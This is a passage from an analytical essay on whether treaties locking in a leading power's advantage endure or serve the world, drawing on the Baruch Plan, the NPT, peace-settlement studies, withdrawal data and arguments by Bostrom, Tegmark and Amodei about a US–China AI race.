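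On 30 December the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A New York Herald Tribune article in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reported that Gromyko had again objected to losing the veto. The proposals still needed the Security Council's approval, and Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that the Soviet Union could block them there. The veto, which the UN Charter had already locked in, thus helped to prevent Baruch's terms from being locked in as well.

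The American monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a little over three years after Baruch's speech. Many policymakers had believed it would last much longer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared American industry to an automobile and Soviet industry to an oxcart. But two senior US science officials had estimated in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and Baruch said only that a rival might need "several years".

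Zaidi and Dafoe find that this confidence weakened American support for a deal, since officials who expected to stay ahead saw little need to compromise. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb and thought he could catch up. Neither government expected its position to weaken, so neither had much reason to settle. Secretary of State James Byrnes at first hoped that the bomb would strengthen his position in negotiations with Moscow. Late in 1945 he concluded that it was not helping and turned to a more cooperative plan.

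A complete monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world was not enough to obtain a treaty. The failure does not by itself prove that large leads do not work. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the plan had too many obstacles for any one of them to be decisive. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have seemed to Moscow like a threat to its survival, and Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Fairer terms might therefore have failed too.

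No terms came into force. The United States kept its bombs, the Soviet Union built its own, and by 1959 the number of nuclear weapons had passed 10,000. A working plan might have prevented that arms race, but it would probably also have left the United States with a lasting advantage, since only American engineers would have had experience building a bomb.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT divides countries into two fixed groups rather than setting a ratio between them. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done. A country that tested later could never qualify, however powerful it became. India, which tested in 1974, has never joined the treaty.

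The other members agree to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Inspectors can check whether a country has diverted uranium, but compliance with article VI is harder to judge because it specifies no deadline or number of weapons.

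The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was originally set to run for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. To win that agreement, the nuclear powers accepted a set of disarmament principles, a stronger review every five years, and a resolution calling for a zone in the Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. That zone still does not exist. By agreeing, the non-nuclear states gave up their best chance to make their continued restraint depend on progress toward these goals. A state can still leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but leaving would harm it far more than voting for another fixed term would have.

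The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted well by most measures, and it has 191 parties. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa dismantled its weapons and then joined. Alliances, cost and American pressure also discouraged many countries from building a bomb, so the treaty is only part of the reason so few have one.

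The complaints concern the nuclear powers' half of the bargain, and they came up again at the review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The conference ended without an agreed document, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the main obstacle at the end was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, but Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities.

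The dispute over Iran hid cooperation among the five nuclear powers. Flatoff and Kimball found that while the five quarrelled about one another's arsenals, they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the text. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became weaker between the first draft and the last, including calls for a successor to New START, criticism of countries that are expanding their arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. That last deletion concerned the central question of lock-in, and it shows that the five either do not regard their status as temporary or are unwilling to say so.

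Observers differ on how much the failures matter. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the five powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026) argues that governments still strongly support the treaty in words but have done little to follow through. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that the legal obligations remain in force, but warned the nuclear powers not to assume that others will keep their promises if they do not keep their own. The three failed conferences are evidence of discontent, but no country has left the treaty because of them so far. The next review is in 2031.

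The five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gained a privileged status and gave up little in return. Most other members gained too, since a country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours also have none. A non-nuclear state can therefore resent the treaty and still prefer it to a world with 25 nuclear powers. The non-nuclear states have not received the disarmament they were promised, although American and Russian arsenals shrank greatly after the Cold War under separate agreements.

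### Why some terms outlasted others

How long the terms lasted depended more on what they required of the weaker side, and on how many countries wanted to keep them, than on the size of the lead. The largest lead, the nuclear monopoly, produced no terms.

A permanent member of the Security Council only has to cast a vote to use its veto. A naval ratio works only if the weaker side refrains from building ships year after year, and any new government can start building. The NPT also requires continual restraint, but a member that breaks it alarms its neighbours as well as the nuclear powers. Many foreign governments shared the benefits of the treaties with China and so had reason to defend them. A treaty between the United States and China that capped Chinese chips would look more like the naval ratio, because it would have two main parties and one of them might come to resent its obligation.

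The longest-lasting terms did not do the most good. Extraterritoriality lasted a century in China and mainly served foreigners, while the naval limits lasted less than 15 years and saved money for every country that signed. But five famous cases are too few to establish a pattern, and historians remember them partly because they were unusual.

### Studies of imposed and negotiated settlements

Political scientists have looked for such patterns in much larger samples. Quackenbush and Venteicher (2008), in *Settlements, Outcomes, and the Recurrence of Conflict*, studied the peace that followed 2,973 militarised disputes between pairs of states from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats of force to full wars. They separated a dispute's *outcome*, meaning who won, from its *settlement*, meaning how it ended politically. In an *imposed settlement* one side dictates the terms, while in a negotiated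 one both sides shape them. Imposed settlements were followed by the most stable peace, and the type of outcome had no significant effect. Senese and Quackenbush (2003) had reported the same advantage for imposed settlements.

They used *survival analysis*, which estimates the risk that peace will break down at each moment, given that it has lasted until then. Small differences in this risk add up over time. With a yearly risk of 6%, for example, peace would have a 29% chance of lasting 20 years, and with a yearly risk of 3%, it would have a 54% chance. The method can also use cases in which peace was still holding when the data ended.

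Senese and Quackenbush explained the result through deterrence. After an imposed settlement, only the loser wants to change the terms, and the winner is usually strong enough to deter it. After a compromise, both sides may be dissatisfied, in which case each has to deter the other. Some imposed settlements are more stable than others, but Peterson and Quackenbush (2010) note in *Not All Peace Years Are Created Equal* that earlier studies tended not to identify why.

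Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, found that ceasefires were significantly more likely to fail if third parties had pushed the two sides into them. Ceasefires lasted longer after wars in which battles had consistently favored the same side. Werner and Yuen conclude that terms hold when they match what each side thinks it could get by fighting again, and that this may matter more than any enforcement measures in the agreement.

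This reconciles most of the findings, because a victor's terms reflect what both sides have just learned about their relative strength, whereas terms an outsider demands may not. It also implies that the advantage of imposed terms should fade if the loser grows stronger. The type of pressure also matters. *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, a later analysis of ceasefires from 1914 to 2001, associates diplomatic pressure with breakdown. It argues that more crippling pressure works differently, because it makes another war more painful and peaceful renegotiation more attractive.

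Peace after a ceasefire also lasts longer where the agreement provides for demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from third parties or joint commissions to settle disputes, even after allowing for how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war was and how strong the two sides were. Werner and Yuen accept that such measures help but think they are often inadequate once one side believes it can win better terms.

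All these results could partly reflect *selection effects*, because cases that receive different kinds of settlement may differ from the start. A state can usually dictate terms only to a badly beaten opponent, which might stay peaceful whatever the terms. Researchers can adjust for the strengths of the two sides, but not for everything the negotiators knew. Selection could also make strong agreements look less effective than they are, if governments use peacekeepers and demilitarised zones mainly when peace looks fragile.

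A further difficulty is that the studies measure how long two countries avoid a new conflict, not how long the terms remain in force. By their measure, the Treaty of Nanking failed after 14 years, when the second war with Britain began. But that war strengthened the treaty's terms, and some of them survived until 1943. By contrast, the Washington treaty's terms ended in 1936, but Japan and the United States did not go to war until 1941.

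### How often states leave treaties

Withdrawal figures better show how long the terms themselves last. Between 1945 and 2004, states ratified multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations 32,021 times and withdrew from them 1,547 times, or about once for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded in that period, only 191 (3.5%) had lost a member through withdrawal. The share was 14% among treaties from the first five years after the Second World War, which had had more time to go out of date.

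Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* uses a different dataset and finds that exit is much rarer, with 572 unilateral withdrawals against 74,255 ratifications from 1945 to 2010. Part of the gap probably comes from how exit is defined. Schmidt counts cases in which one state leaves while the others remain bound. The other dataset's larger total also includes routine departures, such as when countries moved to a revised version of the same treaty.

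Low exit rates do not show that treaties bind states against their will, because governments mostly join treaties whose terms they expect to find acceptable, and the data omit offers they refuse, such as Baruch's. The larger count also leaves out treaties that forbid withdrawal or have no exit clause, which are the strongest attempts to lock in terms. It also excludes treaties between two countries, where recorded withdrawals are far more common. An AI treaty between the United States and China would be in this last group, and it would end if either country withdrew.

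A state that leaves a treaty suffers a measurable but modest loss of cooperation. Schmidt examined the first withdrawal from each of 222 treaties and compared how the remaining members and other countries treated the departing state before and after its exit. Over the next seven years, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it than they otherwise would have. Countries outside the treaty showed no similar reaction. The effect was larger for prominent withdrawals, and after exits from security and economic treaties it extended to agreements on other subjects. A government that believed a treaty was keeping it permanently behind in AI might well accept that loss. The strongest states also leave, and the United States withdrew from multilateral institutions 115 times between 1945 and 2020.

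None of these statistics covers treaties that one country obtained because it led in a new technology. Ceasefires follow fighting, from which both sides learn a good deal about who is stronger. Two governments negotiating over AI would not have had that test, and either could be hiding its best systems. Their relative strength could also change within months rather than over decades. Even if no country withdrew from a technology treaty, the leader could still lose its lead. After 1922 the naval powers kept within their limits on battleships but competed in cruisers, and a cap on chips could similarly shift competition to software.

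## Arguments that locking in the leader's terms is good for the world

A treaty can be good for the leader, or for both signatories, without being good for the world. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people, so both could gain from an agreement that left the other four-fifths worse off.

Four things matter most for the world as a whole: the *risk of catastrophe*, such as nuclear war or AI that nobody can control; *welfare*, or how well people live in every country; *freedom from domination*, meaning that no government can do as it likes to people who cannot hold it to account; and the *capacity to correct mistakes*, including mistakes in the treaty itself. These can conflict, since a world dictatorship might prevent every war but leave everyone dominated. A fair judgement of a treaty also uses only what the signatories could have known at the time, because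 a reckless treaty can turn out well by luck.

The case for locking in the leader's terms has four premises:

1. Without a binding agreement, competition carries a grave risk of war or loss of control.
2. The leader will sign only terms that favour it, so the alternative to an unequal treaty is no treaty.
3. A dominant power keeps the peace and provides things that all countries need.
4. This leader's values are better than its rival's.

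If competition is that dangerous and the leader refuses equal terms, safety requires accepting an unequal treaty. According to the stronger claims about dominance and values, the leader's advantage is a benefit in itself.

### The danger of competing without an agreement

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes what a central authority could prevent. It defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can stop any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could still contain many groups with different goals, as a liberal democracy does.

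Any singleton can solve coordination problems that independent powers may not be able to. Two rivals may both want to end an arms race but continue it because neither trusts the other to stop. Bostrom's other examples include a wasteful race to colonise space, and a single state using a decisive technological advantage to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources.

An ordinary treaty between the United States and China would not create a singleton, since either country could break it, but it might still stop a race to build advanced AI. Whether a treaty is needed to stop the race depends on how dangerous the two governments think the technology is. Suppose that being the only state to control advanced AI is worth 100 to a government, and that an equal balance in which nobody builds it is worth 50. Losing the race and losing control of the AI are each worth 0. Let q be the chance that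 whoever builds the AI loses control of it. If both states build, each is equally likely to finish first.

| Chance of losing control (q) | Both hold back | Only this state builds | Both build | Only the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50 | 95 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 30 | 15 | 0 |

When q is 0.3, each government does better by building, no matter what the other does, so both build and get 35 instead of 50. They need a binding agreement to avoid this. When q is 0.7, neither wants to build if the other holds back, but each would still build if it expected its rival to, so they mainly need a way to reassure each other. When q is 0.05, only a binding agreement would stop the race, but they would gain very little from it.

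Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks the danger is very high. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argues that the United States and China should each adopt national safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as they already do for medicines and aircraft. Companies could sell AI tools that people can control, but could not deploy artificial general intelligence until they showed with numbers that it was safe enough, much as a nuclear operator must show that the yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. If Tegmark is right about the danger and both governments agree with him, a binding treaty may be unnecessary. But Trump's reluctance to add guardrails suggests that at least one government thinks the danger is much lower, in which case self-interest would not be enough.

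The premise is therefore plausible, at least for moderate levels of danger, but it is little help in deciding how long an agreement should last. Suppose that competition carries a 4% yearly risk of catastrophe for ten years, until researchers learn to control advanced AI, and no risk after that. The total risk is 34%, and a ten-year treaty that stopped the race would remove all of it. If the risk is instead 1% a year indefinitely, the total over 50 years is 39%, and a ten-year treaty would only reduce that to 33%.

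A lasting danger would justify a lasting ban on building uncontrollable systems. Such a ban could bind both countries equally, so neither would need to stay ahead unless the ban required an enforcer and only a permanently dominant leader could fill that role.

Bostrom points out that if a state today adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals may overtake it, other states may intervene, people may leave, and more successful societies may inspire reform. He argues that none of these checks would work against a bad singleton, a single authority over the world, so if it goes bad, "a whole civilization goes bad". With good enough surveillance, it might also be stable for ever. A locked-in advantage short of a singleton would weaken some of these checks, most obviously the chance that a rival overtakes the leader.

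Bostrom also suggests that a singleton formed in advance could share benefits more fairly than one formed by whoever wins a decisive advantage. That is a reason to settle terms early, while the sides are roughly equal, rather than when the leader is strongest.

### Whether the leader would really refuse fairer terms

Every leader has a reason to claim that it will accept only favourable terms, even if it would accept less. In Forethought's model, a leader with a 90% chance of winning the race would take any share above 40% rather than go without a deal, so it would be bluffing if it said it would never sign for less than 80%. But with the milder risk aversion considered earlier, the same leader would refuse anything below 81%. The weaker side cannot observe how risk-averse the leader is, so it cannot tell from the announcement whether the leader is bluffing.

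The leader's conduct is better evidence of what terms it will sign than its statements are. In 1921, the United States could outbuild any rival, yet it accepted naval equality with Britain, so it was willing to sign terms that did not preserve its full advantage.

A leader's refusal of an equal treaty can also be sincere but mistaken, as the American position of 1946 shows. The officials who expected the nuclear monopoly to last were not necessarily bluffing, but they overestimated what the United States would have without a deal. If a leader makes that mistake today, an equal treaty may be out of reach, but better information might make it possible.

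Domestic politics can prevent the United States from accepting equal terms even if the president would prefer to compromise. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 opponents can block one when all 100 vote. A president could therefore honestly tell Beijing that the Senate would reject equal terms. But a president could also use hostile senators as an excuse, and one who had never asked them for their votes would have little basis for saying what they would accept.

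Even a leader that insists on unequal terms may not need them forever. Suppose an advantage brings the same benefit every year, and the leader values each year's benefit 5% less than the previous year's. The first 50 years then contain 92% of the value of a permanent advantage. If the weaker side cares more about the distant future, both sides would gain from a treaty that gives the leader something extra now and ends its advantage after 50 years. A leader that refused such a trade would probably have another motive, such as a desire to dominate for its own sake or fear of what its rival would do afterwards. The trade also works badly if the treaty divides something once and for all, as in Forethought's example.

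"No treaty" can mean several things. The United States and China agreed on their channel for AI incidents without settling who would stay ahead. Tegmark's national standards would not need a treaty at first. The claim that the choice is between unequal terms and nothing is most convincing for terms that directly limit the leader's capability, and much less convincing for warnings, safety tests or a ban on particular uses.

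### Whether a dominant power keeps the peace

*Hegemonic stability theory* holds that the world economy, and in some versions world peace, depends on one dominant state. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger developed the economic version in 1973 to explain why the Great Depression was so long and severe. He argued that in a crisis some country has to keep its markets open, continue lending abroad and rescue banks that run out of money. Britain could no longer do this in the 1930s, and the United States was not yet willing to. These services are *public goods*, meaning that other countries benefit from them whether or not they help pay, so each is tempted to leave the job to someone else. A dominant state gains enough from stability to do the job alone.

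Robert Gilpin, a political scientist, extended the theory to war in 1981. In his account, a dominant state sets up an order that suits it, but its position becomes more expensive to maintain and other states catch up. The order then no longer matches the distribution of power, and historically a major war has often decided which state would set up the next order.

Gilpin's theory gives a reason to want permanent dominance, since a leader that never declined would never have to fight a successor. But a treaty that fixed the leader's privileges while other countries kept growing would widen the mismatch between privileges and power that Gilpin considered dangerous. To avoid this, the treaty would also have to preserve the leader's power, for example by capping the chips of every country that might catch up.

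In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane argued that cooperation is hard to organise but possible without a dominant state, with the help of international institutions. In *After Hegemony Cooperation is Still Possible* (2016), he recalled thinking at the time that the United States had already lost its ability to make and enforce the rules of the world economy. Others expected a new era of conflict, but he thought cooperation could continue. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes that a small group of powerful countries can act together as a "global stabilizer" if they have an institution to organise their cooperation.

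If Keohane is right, a leader could help the world by building good institutions while it is strong and then letting its advantage go. That would support locking in some of the rules, but not the leader's advantage.

The evidence on war is more disputed. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a *unipolar* world, which has only one great power, is durable and peaceful. No other state starts a contest for leadership because none can expect to win. The dominant power can also settle quarrels among the others, since whichever side it supports will almost certainly win. Wohlforth thought the main threat to this peace was that the United States might disengage.

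In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but points out that all other kinds of war are still possible. The United States was at war for 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The table gives Monteiro's figures, with a last row calculated from his counts of wars. A *great-power year* is one year for one great power, so a year with six great powers counts as six.

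| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two great powers, 1946–89 | One great power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of those years spent at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars involving great powers | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| Wars per calendar year | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

By Monteiro's measures, unipolarity is easily the most warlike arrangement. But these measures describe how often a typical great power fights. Unipolarity no longer ranks worst when the measure is how often wars involving any great power begin. Such wars began about once every four years when there were several great powers, once every five or six years under unipolarity, and once every 15 years during the Cold War, when there were two. None of these figures reflects the size of the wars, and the period with several great powers includes both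 world wars.

Monteiro's explanation concerns small states that cannot deter the dominant power. In a unipolar world, a small state that the dominant power threatens cannot turn to another great power for protection, as it could if there were two. If it doubts the dominant power's intentions, it may try to arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons, and the dominant power may attack to prevent this. If the dominant power withdraws from a region instead, the states there may fight one another. Monteiro does not claim to have tested the theory, because the unipolar period is too short.

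Wohlforth (2012), in a review of Monteiro's article, called its measures a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". Both wars soon turned into campaigns against insurgents, and these account for well over 90% of the casualties and costs of all American wars since 1990. By other measures, such as the number of people killed or the chance that any given state will be at war, he considered the period the most peaceful since the modern state system began in the 17th century. Terhalle (2011), in *Is Unipolarity Peaceful?*, also thinks unipolarity is more peaceful than theorists predict, and faults Monteiro for overlooking domestic politics in the countries the dominant power targets.

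These findings are compatible, because a world with one great power may have few deaths in war overall and still expose weak states to attack by a power they cannot resist. Such a world would do well on the risk of catastrophe and badly on freedom from domination. *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (Monteiro 2014) similarly finds that American preponderance brings large benefits but that maintaining it involves frequent war. It is hard to know how much American dominance contributed to the low death toll, since nuclear weapons and the spread of democracy could have had the same effect. This debate also predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

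Advanced AI could make dominance more dangerous for other countries than it was after 1990. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that nuclear deterrence may not be reliable against an authoritarian state with powerful AI, which might locate nuclear submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch. The same reasoning applies to a democratic state. Monteiro's theory treats Russia, China and the other nuclear states as relatively safe from the dominant power because they can deter it. If AI took away that ability, they would be in the same position as Iraq in 2003, though the theory does not cover a leader strong enough to control every other state's behaviour.

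### Whether the leader has better values

Most advocates of an American lead want democracies in particular to dominate, because they expect an authoritarian leader to be much worse. Amodei gives an influential version of this argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and thinks that surveillance and propaganda may favour dictators. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives.

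In his "entente strategy," a coalition of democracies secures its supply of chips, develops AI quickly, and blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition uses AI to gain military superiority and offers a share of AI's benefits to any country that supports its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accept, its worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they do better by giving up the competition and taking the same offer than by facing a superior opponent.

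This is close to what Gruber calls go-it-alone power. Amodei says that "even just a temporary" advantage would help, but he hopes democracies could make it durable. He writes that this could, at best, lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the position they had when the Soviet Union fell.

Part of the argument is strong. China has one of the lowest scores for liberal democracy, and its government already uses AI for surveillance and repression. Chinese citizens who oppose this cannot vote the government out. If either China or the United States had to set the terms for AI, a good reason to prefer the United States is that its voters, courts or journalists might correct a bad decision.

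But only the leading country's own citizens can vote in its elections, and Americans, for example, are about 4% of the world's people. A coalition of every democracy would still represent only 26%, according to *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). A coalition limited to liberal democracies would represent 7%. Other countries might benefit from the coalition's decisions, but they could not remove it from power. Democracy at home therefore makes a leading country more likely to treat others well, but does not protect them if it treats them badly.

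Tegmark's main objection is that trying to gain the advantage could destroy everyone. If democracies race, he argues, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will take risks with safety. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either builds an AI that nobody can control. He thinks people are closer to building such systems than to knowing how to control them. In 2026 Amodei replied to arguments of this kind that losing control is a real risk but not an inevitable or even probable one, and that predictions based on abstract reasoning about AI have often been wrong.

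A commenter on Tegmark's essay wrote that the main disagreement is whether losing control of AI is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose a race would raise the chance of losing control from 10% to 20% but cut the chance of permanent authoritarian rule from 40% to 20%. If the two outcomes are equally bad, racing is better because it lowers the total chance of disaster from 50% to 40%. If losing control is more than twice as bad as permanent authoritarian rule, racing is worse. People who share Amodei's values can therefore reject his strategy, and people who share Tegmark's fears can accept it if they are pessimistic enough about dictatorship.

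A treaty that ended the race would answer much of Tegmark's objection, but the prospect of permanent terms could make the race worse before anyone signed. If both governments expected the terms to last forever, being ahead on the day of signing would be worth far more than if the terms expired after ten years. Both would therefore be under more pressure to take risks before signing, which is the period that worries Tegmark.

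His own plan also raises the problem of domination. Once the United States and China have adopted safety standards, he expects them to join in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into doing the same. This may be justified if a single careless country could cause a catastrophe, but most countries would still live under rules that two governments chose for them.

### When the leader changes

A more basic weakness of the argument from values is that a treaty gives an advantage to a state, and that state may later have a very different government. If the terms are hard to change, they will serve the new government just as well as the old one.

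Recent events in the United States support this worry. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index scores countries from 0 to 1 on the quality of their elections, civil liberties, the rule of law, and judicial and legislative checks on the executive. The United States fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, its lowest score since 1965. In 2025 alone it dropped from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, and V-Dem no longer classifies it as a liberal democracy. Nord and colleagues report that a decline of this size took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in India under Narendra Modi.

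The score for legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year, its lowest level in more than a century. The score for judicial constraints fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. These declines matter for a treaty because the legislature and the courts would have to stop a president from misusing an advantage over other countries.

The US scores for elections have stayed stable so far, but V-Dem reassesses them only in election years, so the 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 vote. The next reassessment will cover the November 2026 midterms. The index also depends heavily on the judgement of country experts, so the direction of change is more certain than the exact numbers. China still scores far lower, so the comparison Amodei relies on continues to favour the United States. But the gap between the two countries narrowed by more than a fifth of the scale in two years,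 which is about the length of the lead Anthropic hopes to secure.

Democracies can also recover. Nord and colleagues list ten countries, including Brazil and Poland, where an earlier decline has recently reversed. An election was the turning point in most of them. But recovery is often incomplete. Poland is still less democratic than it was in 2015, and Zambia has started to decline again. Worldwide, 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005.

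How much the risk of decline matters depends on how long the advantage lasts and how easily the leader recovers. Suppose a democratic leader has a 1% chance each year of ceasing to be a democracy. The table shows the chance that it is a democracy at later dates, for different yearly chances of becoming one again.

| Yearly chance of recovery | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
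| 3% | 92% | 78% | 75% |
| 0.5% | 91% | 65% | 37% |
| None | 90% | 61% | 13% |

The chance of recovery makes almost no difference over ten years, but over 200 years it determines whether the leader is more likely than not to be a democracy. A permanent advantage might make recovery less likely by removing some of the outside pressures that Bostrom describes. An undemocratic government with the world's best AI could also watch its opponents more closely than any government in V-Dem's records. The rival might change too, and a treaty that held back an authoritarian China would continue to hold it back if it became a democracy.

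Amodei recognises much of this problem. In his 2026 essay he writes that some democratic safeguards are already eroding, and that AI could help governments evade others because so few people are needed to operate it. For example, a handful of officials could command an army of drones. He still thinks democracies must arm themselves with AI, but proposes an absolute ban on using it for mass surveillance of their own citizens or mass propaganda. He also wants an international taboo on the worst uses, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity.

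The case for permanence is stronger for such rules than for the leader's advantage. A ban on AI-run mass surveillance would protect people from both the leader and its rival. If the leader became a dictatorship, the ban would still protect people, provided someone could enforce it, while an advantage in chips would only make the dictatorship stronger.

### A temporary or a permanent advantage

The argument from values best supports a short advantage. The American and Chinese political systems differ enough to matter while governments decide how to use the first very powerful AI systems. The leading country is unlikely to change its character completely in a few years, though the V-Dem figures show how much it can change. Nobody signing a treaty today could know which country would deserve the advantage beyond a few decades.

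The danger of racing can also justify unequal terms for a limited time, if the leader would not accept equal ones and the treaty makes a catastrophe much less likely. A weaker side might reasonably accept ten years in second place to avoid a 5% risk of a war that would kill hundreds of millions of people. The same danger could justify permanent rules against certain weapons or uncontrollable systems, as long as the rules bind the leader too.

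A permanent advantage is much harder to justify. The danger would have to be permanent and too great for any joint institution to contain, and the leader would have to remain willing and fit to contain it under every future government. Gilpin's fear of wars between rising and declining powers gives some support to a permanent advantage, but Keohane's argument that institutions can take over from a dominant state weighs against it. The leader's fitness is the hardest condition to meet, because it concerns governments that do not yet exist and that the treaty would make harder to resist.

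## Arguments that it is bad for the world

Four arguments against locking in a leading power's terms concern moral uncertainty, the correction of mistakes, the fairness of the bargain, and domination. None assumes that the leader is worse than its rival. They start from three other possibilities. The leader could keep its elections, courts and free press forever and still be wrong about what is good. It could have the right values but have obtained its terms unfairly. Or it could treat other countries well while holding power over them that they cannot check.

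### Uncertainty about whose values are right

The argument from moral uncertainty is that nobody can be sure whose values are right, and that it is therefore better to divide the future among several value systems than to stake all of it on one. A future in which several value systems keep real influence has *moral diversity*. Forethought counts moral diversity in favour of a deal signed while the two powers' odds are close to even, because neither power then ends up with nearly everything.

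Suppose an impartial observer sees a 60% chance that the leader's values are right and a 40% chance that its rival's are. The observer scores the future from 0 to 1 by whichever values are right, and resources held by the side with the wrong values count for nothing. If the leader gets everything, the expected score is 0.60. The score for a 60/40 split depends on how quickly returns diminish. If value grows with the square root of a side's share, the split scores

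0.6 × √0.6 + 0.4 × √0.4 ≈ 0.72.

If value is *linear*, so that doubling a share doubles its value, the split scores only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the observer should prefer to give the leader everything.

| How value grows with a side's share | Leader gets everything | 60/40 split | 99/1 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, for both sides | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Linear, for both sides | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
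| Linear for the leader, but 1% fully satisfies the rival | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.99 |

The last row covers values that a small share of resources can satisfy completely. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives a far-future example. Most people might want a world that is good by common-sense standards, which one galaxy could provide, while a minority of utilitarians want as much wellbeing as the universe can hold. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy, each group gets nearly everything it wants.

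The case for sharing also weakens as confidence in the leader's values grows. With square-root returns, an observer who was 90% sure of those values would do best to give the leader about 99% of the resources, and this would score only slightly higher than giving the leader everything (0.906 compared with 0.900).

Governments also represent value systems poorly. Suppose the observer gives the leader's values a 40% chance of being right, the rival's 30%, and values that neither government holds the other 30%. With square-root returns, a 60/40 split between the two powers has an expected value of 0.50, while a 40/30/30 split that includes those other values has an expected value of 0.58. If uncertainty is a reason for the leader to share with its rival, it is also a reason for both to share with everyone else. And a tolerant country with many religions and philosophies might preserve more moral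 diversity than two governments that each suppress dissent.

Believers in moral progress reply instead that the leader can work out the right values later, with help from far more capable AI. Readers of early drafts told Forethought that even a global dictator might do this. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it. If there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, the correct view might be so strange that people who learned it would not want to act on it. If there are no such facts, people who start from different values have little reason to end up agreeing.

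### What moral trade could add

Two sides with different values may do better by trading than by each using its own share alone. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In one of his examples, Victoria, a vegetarian, worries about animal suffering, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria starts giving 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the trade makes the world better.

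Trade can work even between opponents. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The two gifts would roughly cancel out, so they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which both of them support. Similarly, if the United States and China were each about to spend $1 billion backing opposite sides in another country's civil war, and both would rather fund vaccines, they could agree to spend the $2 billion on vaccines.

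Locking in a leader's advantage could in some cases do harm even by the leader's own standards, because it could prevent trades that would benefit both sides. Each party must prefer a trade to what would happen without it, so a party with nothing to offer cannot trade. Once the weaker side has lost most of its resources and freedom of action, it has little left to give in exchange for things it cares about more than the leader does.

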